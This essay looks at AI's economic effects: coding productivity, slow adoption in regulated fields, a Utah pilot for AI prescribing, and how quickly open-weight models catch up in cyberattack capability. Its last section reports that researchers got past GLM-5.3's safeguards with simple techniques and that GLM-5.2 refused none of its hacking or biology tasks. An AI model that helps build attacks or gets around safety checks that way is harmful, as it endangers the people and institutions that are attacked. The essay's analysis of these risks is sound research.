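A 180% rise means k is 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, releases grow by 30%, as Demirer and colleagues found. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. Coding's real share may differ, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The downloads suggest that demand is also a limit, since users have only so much time for new software.

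None of this is visible yet in national statistics. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years. But even a large effect on programming would be hard to see there. If programmers earn 2% of American wages and become 30% more productive over two years, that will add about 0.3 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. Recessions, investment and changes in the mix of jobs can each change growth by more than that. The statistic is good evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but provides little evidence about individual industries.

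### Will adoption stay slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up product development or adoption.

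They expect safety to slow adoption most where mistakes are serious. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Organizations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the factory around many small motors. Finally, regulators limit what companies may do without human approval, and they tend to be strictest where the risks are greatest.

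Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. A survey they cite found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and AI companies' revenue has grown many times since.

Critics of this view point out that an office needs very little new equipment to adopt AI. A factory had to buy motors and rebuild its floor, but an employee can start using AI in a web browser, often before the employer has a policy on it. AI suppliers do need data centers, but they are adding them fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new computing capacity installed each quarter doubles every nine months. AI can also help companies adopt it by writing the software that connects it to their records or by training their staff.

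AI can speed up its own installation more easily than it can build trust in its use. It can write the software that connects it to existing systems in an afternoon, but it can't accept legal liability or license itself. It also can't produce years of safety data in a week, although simulations may reduce how much is needed.

Self-driving cars mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly in high-risk fields, since Waymo has needed years to show that its cars are safe and to expand from city to city. But a robotaxi company also needs cars, depots and staff in each city, so we can't tell from the delay how slowly software alone would spread in a field with similar risks.

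Medical prescribing is a better test because it needs no new machinery. In October 2026 a pilot began in Utah that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

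Utah's rules set thresholds by number of patients rather than years, so at 20 patients a day Nolla would pass the last one, 500 patients, in 25 days. That is far quicker than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument might suggest, but it depends on the low stakes. If none of the first 500 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 0.6%, by the same reasoning as for Waymo's miles without a death. That rate may be tolerable for a rash from a skin cream but not for internal bleeding from a blood thinner, so riskier drugs would need much larger trials. Other states also have to agree. Adoption will probably be quick for a few simple uses and slow for the rest.

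### Dangerous capabilities don't wait for employers

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that offices and hospitals will adopt AI slowly, criminals could get a dangerous capability within months, because they don't need a regulator's approval or have to retrain staff.

Attackers can also tolerate much less reliable AI than employers can. An employer has to pay for checking the AI's work and for the mistakes that slip through, whereas a hacker finds out immediately whether an attack has worked and usually loses only the cost of running the AI if it fails. If each attempt costs $100 and one in ten succeeds, a working attack costs $1,000 on average. Few employers could use an AI that failed nine times in ten. Epoch AI reports that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Firefox's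 developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

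AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that spring's jump in hacking ability. Open-weight models have since repeated it. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's public weights from November, again a gap of about five months. The new simulations have stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest.

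The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but none of this is possible once people have downloaded a model's weights. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found a similar problem in the previous version, GLM-5.2. It refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

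Restricting access to a closed model can be worthwhile even if an open-weight one will match it within months, as long as people use the delay. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived, a delay of five months. The title of Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes too far.

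After a vulnerability is found, developers still have to write a fix and organizations have to install it, and they may be as slow to do that as to adopt AI. Suppose a hospital needs a year to update its computers after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model. With a lag of four to seven months, criminals could use that ability against the hospital for at least five months. Slow adoption therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and can make it worse.

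The damage from AI hacking so far is hard to measure. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October as the point when the risks began to materialize. But defenders who use AI to find and report flaws also add to disclosures, so a rise can partly reflect better defense.

Some dangerous capabilities may spread more slowly than hacking. Breaking into a computer takes little besides another computer, but making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. An open-weight model could give someone better instructions within months of the leading closed models, but the lags researchers have measured don't show how long the other obstacles would remain.
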